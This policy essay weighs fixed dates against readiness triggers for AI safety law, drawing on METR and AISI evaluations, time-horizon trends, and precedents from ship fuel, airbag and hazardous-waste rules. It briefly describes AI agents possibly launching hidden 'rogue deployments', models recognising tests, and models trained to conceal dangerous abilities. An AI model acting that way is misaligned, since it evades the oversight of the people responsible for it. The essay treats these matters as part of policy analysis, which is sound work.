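Product law usually relies on standards bodies, which are good at turning a measurement that experts already accept into a pass mark that anyone can apply. Nemecek and colleagues describe how the United States certifies cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. A standard sets the requirements, accredited private laboratories test each product instead of the firm that sells it, and NIST, the national standards agency, validates the results. A similar arrangement could work for weight security, but not yet for misalignment, because there is no accepted measurement to standardise. Company engineers on the standards committees would also have a reason to go slowly, as they would under the AI Act's proposed trigger. Excluding them would remove that incentive, but the committees would lose much of their expertise.

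A government institute such as AISI has no product to sell, and AISI has already published embarrassing findings about a leading developer's model, Mythos 5. But AISI shared responsibility for the harm, because it had deliberately given the model internet access in the test runs behind those findings. That was its normal practice then but no longer is. A government institute also answers to ministers, and an administration opposed to regulation could leave it without the staff to reach a verdict.

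METR's work shows that an independent evaluator can learn a lot when companies cooperate. For a study covering February and March 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. It gave little weight to tests of how often models misbehave in artificial situations. METR now thinks that checking a whole company periodically is more promising than checking one model at release. A readiness trigger relies on a single declaration that a safety method works, but that declaration would also need to be checked regularly.

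METR's dependence on the companies it assesses is a serious weakness. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and it has no veto over what they publish about risk, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Three weeks later METR published its conclusions on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but readers cannot check the conclusion without the evidence, and a court reviewing a declaration of readiness would need to see it.

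Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. This is a strong objection to making METR a certifier by law, but METR's public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that the ties haven't silenced it. Many people able to do this work have worked with or alongside the developers, so rules as strict as those for accountants might leave few candidates.

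Any certifier with that much access also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026, and that in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Developers know their models best but also have the most reason to slant the answer. Under a readiness trigger, they would want to tell a regulator that their models are safe enough to release and that no method of proving this is ready yet. Both claims can be true at once, as the October review shows, so the second is hard to dismiss as an excuse. Anthropic has been fairly open about its doubts over the first. It lists among the limitations of its August assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow. But METR's *Review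 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used the same data, read an uncertain case less favourably and found it plausible that models covered by the assessment had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

A workable arrangement would probably have developers supply the data, independent laboratories run the tests and a public authority declare whether a method is ready. This would help with weight security and incident detection. For misalignment, it would make assessments of readiness more honest, but it would not produce a method to certify.

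### What sixteen months means

A certifier also has to keep pace with the models. METR measures model progress by time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined as how long humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

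The EU postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI by sixteen months. At METR's pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would double about 4.4 times during that delay, growing about 22-fold. Models would go from managing 27-hour tasks to managing tasks of nearly 600 hours, or about fifteen working weeks.

This does not make AI 22 times as dangerous. The horizon is measured mostly on software tasks, and a model still fails half the tasks at that length. Many of the systems covered by the rules the EU postponed, such as tools that sort job applications, may not change much in sixteen months. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

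The estimated pace seems fairly solid on those tasks. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers took, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error of that size would put the sixteen-month growth between about 16-fold and 31-fold. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that applied equally to every model would not change the growth rate.

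In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests that their horizon on ordinary work is roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continues, the 22-fold figure is too high for the kind of work companies give their models.

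Even a slower pace would cause trouble for certifiers, because their tests stop working. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. Harder tests require much more skilled work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, and tasks 22 times as long would take about 70,000 hours, or 35 years of full-time work for one person. A safety method that passed on the models available at the start of a sixteen-month wait might also fail on those available at the end, for instance because newer models are better at recognising tests.

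### Dates set far ahead also go stale

Supporters of triggers can reply that fast progress is a reason to avoid calendar dates. A legislator who chooses a date three years ahead is guessing at conditions after ten doublings of the time horizon, about a thousand-fold increase. The duty may start long after the danger has arrived, or require a test that every model by then passes or recognises. O'Keefe and Frazier prefer a trigger partly because nobody can choose the right date.

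Their point about choosing the date is correct, but a trigger's wording also goes out of date. In their sample bill, both the $10 million threshold for training costs and the comparison with the internet may look odd in three years. A duty with an outdated fixed deadline still starts, perhaps too late or with the wrong content, and firms have had a reason to prepare for it. If a trigger's test is outdated, the duty may never start, or may start because an official approved a method that worked only on weaker models.

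A rule is less likely to be outdated when it takes effect if its start date is near. California's frontier law started about three months after the governor signed it, and the length of tasks AI can complete, which METR calls the time horizon, takes longer than that to double. But a firm that has to invent something needs more time, and in two years the horizon would grow about a hundred-fold at METR's pace. Drafters can partly avoid the problem by requiring a result instead of a technique. California's 1960s car emissions limits named no device, so carmakers could meet them by any means. A rule that hired attackers must fail to steal a model's weights would likewise stay current, because the attackers would use whatever tools exist that year. Nobody can yet state the equivalent result for misalignment, so a duty with a fixed date could only require inputs, such as staff, computing power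 and access for outside evaluators, with no assurance that they would be enough.

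## Combining dates and triggers in one rule

A fixed date can become outdated and a trigger may never be met, so drafters often combine the two in one rule to offset the weaknesses of each. American and international lawmakers did this in different ways for ship fuel, car crashes and hazardous waste.

In 2008 the governments in the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, agreed to limit the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.50% by weight from 1 January 2020, down from the 3.50% limit that applied from 2012. According to IMO, they also agreed to review by 2018 whether refiners would supply enough cleaner fuel, and could defer the limit to 2025 if not. They kept the 2020 date.

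*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984), issued by the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, required all new cars from September 1989 to protect people in the front seats automatically, with airbags or with belts that closed around them. But the government would cancel the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable laws requiring seat-belt use before 1 April 1989. Too few states did, and NHTSA later noted that carmakers have had to provide automatic protection since the late 1980s.

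The waste rule comes from the U.S. Congress's *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, which required the EPA to decide, for each waste, whether companies could still put it in the ground untreated. If the EPA had not decided on a waste by 8 May 1990, the law automatically banned its land disposal.

### Who can trip the trigger, and on what evidence

A trigger is safer when whoever controls it gains from it firing, which is why independent suppliers mattered so much in California. The 1984 car rule gave control to state legislatures. The government reasoned that enforced belt laws would bring the greatest benefits soonest, at almost no extra cost. But carmakers would avoid the cost of airbags if enough states passed such laws, so they had a reason to spend money on lobbying instead of engineering, and they lobbied hard. If they had succeeded, people in the remaining states could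 have had neither a belt law nor automatic protection.

That rule at least relied on a count of people living under belt laws, although officials still had to judge whether each law met the conditions. The ship-fuel review needed a forecast of whether there would be enough fuel in 2020. A study for IMO by the consultancy CE Delft concluded that there would be, but a rival study, paid for by oil and shipping associations, found the date unworkable.

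*Potential supply of IMO low sulphur marine fuel from EU refineries* (Tallett, 2017) presented the case of the rival study, which projected a shortfall of 25% to 32% unless refineries built more capacity to remove sulphur. According to Tallett, CE Delft had assumed that they would build it. But a refiner would pay for that capacity only if it expected the 2020 limit to hold, so the evidence for the decision depended partly on the decision itself. A trigger for AI safety would have the same circularity if officials had to predict whether evaluators would be ready, but not if they tested a method that already exists.

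The forecasts may not have mattered much. IBIA, the trade association for ship-fuel suppliers, wrote in *Global cap in 2020* that the studies had little effect on political positions that were already fixed. The EU countries all wanted 2020, and another study had just estimated that waiting until 2025 would cause more than 570,000 extra premature deaths. The feared shortage does not seem to have lasted. By March 2021, BIMCO (2021), a shipowners' association, reported that the new low-sulphur fuel was established and that the most common price gap was $118 a tonne, though the pandemic had also disrupted demand.

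### How long the clock runs

The deadline has to give firms time to build or buy what they need. Congress set the earliest deadlines for the most dangerous wastes: 24 months for dioxins and certain solvents, and 32 months for a list that included liquids with high levels of cyanide or arsenic. The EPA had to rank the rest by hazard and volume and finish a third of them by 45 months, two-thirds by 55 and all by 66.

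The car rule required carmakers to comply in 10% of the cars they built from September 1986, 25% a year later and 40% the year after that, before it applied to every car. During those three years, a car that protected the driver without an automatic belt, usually with an airbag, counted as one and a half cars. A company making 100,000 cars in the first year could therefore comply by fitting automatic belts in 10,000 cars or airbags in about 6,700. The credit rewarded the technology officials thought more promising without requiring it. Driver-side airbags spread, but according to a history from IIHS, an insurers' road-safety institute, the market overtook the rule, so it is hard to know how much the credit contributed.

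Ships got no such phase-in. IBIA asked for one because owners would not buy more expensive fuel before they had to, so most of the world's fleet would switch almost overnight. Tallett pointed out that refiners had taken 10 to 20 years, in stages, to remove sulphur from petrol and diesel. It helped that IMO's members finished their review early. IMO's *Effective Date of Implementation of the Fuel Oil Standard in Regulation 14.1.3* (2016) confirmed the date on 28 October 2016, 38 months ahead. If they had waited until the end of 2018, refiners would have had only one year's notice.

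### Reviews that can only delay

The ship-fuel review could delay the deadline but not bring it forward. Until October 2016, it could therefore benefit only shipowners who had not prepared, by giving them another five years. Tallett blamed uncertainty about the deadline for low spending on scrubbers, which clean a ship's exhaust so that it can keep burning cheap high-sulphur fuel.

| Date | Ships with scrubbers | Includes ships with scrubbers on order? |
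|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 140 | Yes |
| January 2017 | 305 | Yes |
| January 2020 | 2,011 | No |
| March 2021 | 3,935 | No |

The first two counts come from IHS Markit, a data company, and the last two from BIMCO. The jump after 2017 fits Tallett's explanation but does not prove it. Outside a few coastal zones with stricter limits, a scrubber saved its owner no money before 2020, so many owners would have waited even if the date had been certain.

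If a review can bring dates forward as well as delay them, as under the Montreal Protocol, a firm hoping for delay also risks an earlier deadline. A drafter who can't get such a provision should at least schedule only one review and hold it early.

### What happens if nobody acts

Congress wrote the waste law expecting the EPA to be late. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, a law journal article, notes that many of the law's provisions took effect without any action by the agency. People in the industry called them "hammers".

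The gentler version applied at 45 and 55 months. If the EPA had not dealt with a waste that was due by then, companies could still bury it, but only at a site that met the requirements for new landfills, such as double liners. The producer also had to certify that it had looked for treatment capacity and found no practical alternative. At 66 months, the outright ban applied instead.

The EPA issued rules for the first two groups in August 1988 and June 1989. But Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Waste Disposal Deadlines Approaching* reported that the agency had missed both deadlines and that the gentler provisions applied. Both can be true if the rules left some wastes without a treatment standard. The article also quoted a view that the missed dates had made the programme look less severe than companies expected. However, the EPA announced the last scheduled rule on 8 May 1990, the day the ban would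 have taken effect (EPA 1990).

The same law gave the EPA six months to decide on any waste it listed as hazardous after 1984, with no automatic ban if it was late. According to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, the agency missed those deadlines, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued. The agency then agreed to a court-supervised schedule and issued the remaining rules between 1991 and 1998.

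This is about as close to a controlled comparison as regulation offers, because one agency worked under one law with and without a hammer. The hammer may not explain the whole difference, since the agency may have put the older wastes first because there were more of them. Still, the same agency usually missed its deadlines under the Clean Air Act.

The hammer probably worked because it changed what the industry wanted. A company that produced waste needed the EPA to publish a treatment standard, since the alternative was a ban. Under a readiness trigger, the same company would have been better off if the EPA published nothing.

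The threatened default has to be believable, though. Congress chose a milder one for businesses that produced small amounts of waste. If the EPA missed its March 1986 deadline for them, they would have to follow a short set of rules written into the statute. An automatic ban on new AI models would be more like the power to shut down the car industry, which the judges in 1973 did not believe anyone would use.

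### Who gets extra time

The waste law allowed two kinds of delay. The EPA could postpone a ban for a particular waste until enough treatment capacity existed, but for no more than two years. A single company could get another year, renewable once, if it had a binding contract to provide the capacity and events outside its control had held it up. The longest possible delay was therefore four years, during which the waste could go only to landfills that met the newer requirements.

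IBIA proposed something similar for ships that had ordered scrubbers but could not get them fitted in time. The EU's milestone extensions for medical devices also depended on something the firm had done, but a filing is easier to fake than a contract with another company that expects to be paid. For ships that could not find the right fuel, the shipping rules provide a form to report it, which the Palau Ship Registry circulated to its shipowners in 2020. A shortage in one port then excuses one ship, and the deadline still applies to everyone else.

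### A draft rule for testing models before release

Suppose a legislature wants outside experts to test, before release, whether the most capable AI models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It passes a law on 1 January 2027 with these clauses. The numbers are only illustrative.

- **Start.** The duty begins one year after the regulator approves a second independent test method, or on 1 January 2029 if that is sooner.
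- **Who can trip it.** Anyone may submit a method, but the two must come from separate organisations that no covered developer owns or funds. The government pays a prize for each of the first two it approves.
- **Evidence.** The regulator tries the method on 40 models. It must catch at least 18 of 20 that testers have trained to have a dangerous ability and hide it, and clear at least 18 of 20 harmless ones.
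- **Fallback.** If there are not two approved methods by 2029, a developer must give an independent evaluator 60 days with each new model before release and publish the evaluator's report. Approved methods replace this three months after the second approval.
- **Extra time.** A developer can get up to six months if it filed a testing plan by 1 July 2027, signed a contract with an evaluator by 1 December 2027, and can show that the evaluator caused the delay. It must follow the 60-day fallback in the meantime.
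- **Review.** Every year the regulator tries the approved methods on newer models and withdraws those that fail. If that leaves fewer than two, the fallback returns. No review can move the 2029 date.

The fallback needs no official finding, and an inspector can see whether a report exists. Shipping regulators eventually adopted a similarly simple check. Port inspectors can't watch what a ship burns on the high seas, so IMO's members banned ships without scrubbers from carrying high-sulphur fuel, as Lewins and Loxham record in a law paper.

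The 60-day wait also follows the waste law in making the fallback harder than the approved tests. If the fallback were easier, developers would prefer a regulator that never approved anything. Suppose an approved test takes two weeks. Once two methods had passed, a developer that releases three models a year would save 138 days of waiting a year, so after 2029 it would want the methods approved.

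### Three ways it could go

The table compares the draft with a law that simply requires "independent evaluation" from 1 January 2029, and with one that has the draft's trigger but no date or fallback.

| Scenario | Draft rule | Date only | Trigger only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods early: second approval on 1 July 2027 | Approved tests from 1 July 2028 | Evaluation from 1 January 2029 | Approved tests from 1 July 2028 |
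| Methods late: second approval on 1 July 2029 | 60-day access from 1 January 2029, approved tests from 1 October 2029 | Evaluation from 1 January 2029, with no approved test | Approved tests from 1 July 2030 |
| Regulator approves nothing | 60-day access from 1 January 2029 | Evaluation from 1 January 2029, with no approved test | No duty |

If methods come early, the draft starts the duty six months sooner than the date alone would. Those six months probably cover one or two releases per developer, and models' time horizon would roughly triple at the recent pace METR has measured. Extra time matters most in this case, because every developer would be looking for an evaluator at once. A developer that signed a contract in November 2027 and is stuck in a queue can get until 1 January 2029, while one that didn't sign must find an evaluator by July 2028 or hold back its next model.

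Developers would still have some reason to delay the methods. Suppose the duty costs one of them $30 million a year. Under the draft, the duty could start no earlier than 1 January 2028, and stalling could delay it by at most a year, saving the developer at most $30 million. With the trigger alone, stalling would save money for as long as it worked, and avoiding the duty for good would be worth about $300 million at an interest rate of 10%.

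If methods come late, the draft takes effect 18 months before the trigger alone would, but with a weaker duty. Sixty days of access guarantees only that somebody outside the company has looked. A skilled evaluator could find a great deal, but a cheap one could write a bland report. The date alone has a worse version of this problem, because the developer could choose a two-day test and still technically comply.

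If the regulator does nothing, someone else has to enforce the draft. The Environmental Defense Fund could sue the EPA over late rules, and a legislature could let state attorneys general or campaign groups sue a developer that released a model without a report. Without such a clause, a hostile administration could ignore the fallback as easily as a plain deadline, and both columns would be little better than the trigger.

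### Objections

European lawmakers would object that the rule is complex, since in 2026 they rejected a trigger with backstop dates for the sake of legal certainty. The draft partly answers this objection, because a developer knows the latest start date from the day the law passes and always gets a full year's notice of an earlier one, whereas the Commission's proposal gave six months for some systems. But the developer still can't know which date will apply until the second approval. A legislature that thinks methods are years away should probably drop the trigger, keep the fallback and use the saved effort to define an independent evaluator. Small developers would also need help with the filings, because they would lose any chance of extra time if they missed one.

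Lobbying is harder to address. Firms will press officials wherever a decision can change their costs, and the car rule showed that a numerical condition may only move the pressure to different officials. Leaving out any review that could delay the start gives firms one less decision to lobby over, but the legislature can still change the date by passing another law, as the EU did in 2026. The fallback does remove the excuse the EU used, that the tools for complying were missing, because it only requires firms to let an evaluator in for 60 days.

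I think the most serious worry is that the regulator will approve weak methods to start the clock. Suppliers would want approval to win the prize, officials to show progress, and developers, after 2029, to avoid the 60-day wait. The trial gives some protection. A method that catches only 70% of dangerous models has about a 3.5% chance of catching at least 18 of 20, compared with 15% for at least 9 of 10 in a smaller trial. But if its supplier could try ten times on fresh models, the chance of passing at least once would be about 30%, so the rule should limit each supplier to one attempt a year.

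This kind of trial cannot show whether a model that testers taught to hide an ability behaves like one that learned to hide it on its own. Requiring two methods helps only if they miss different things, and two suppliers who read the same research may well produce methods that miss the same things. The yearly retests would catch some of these failures after the fact. The government could hold back half of each prize until the method passes its first retest, which would give suppliers a reason to build for next year's models as well as this year's.
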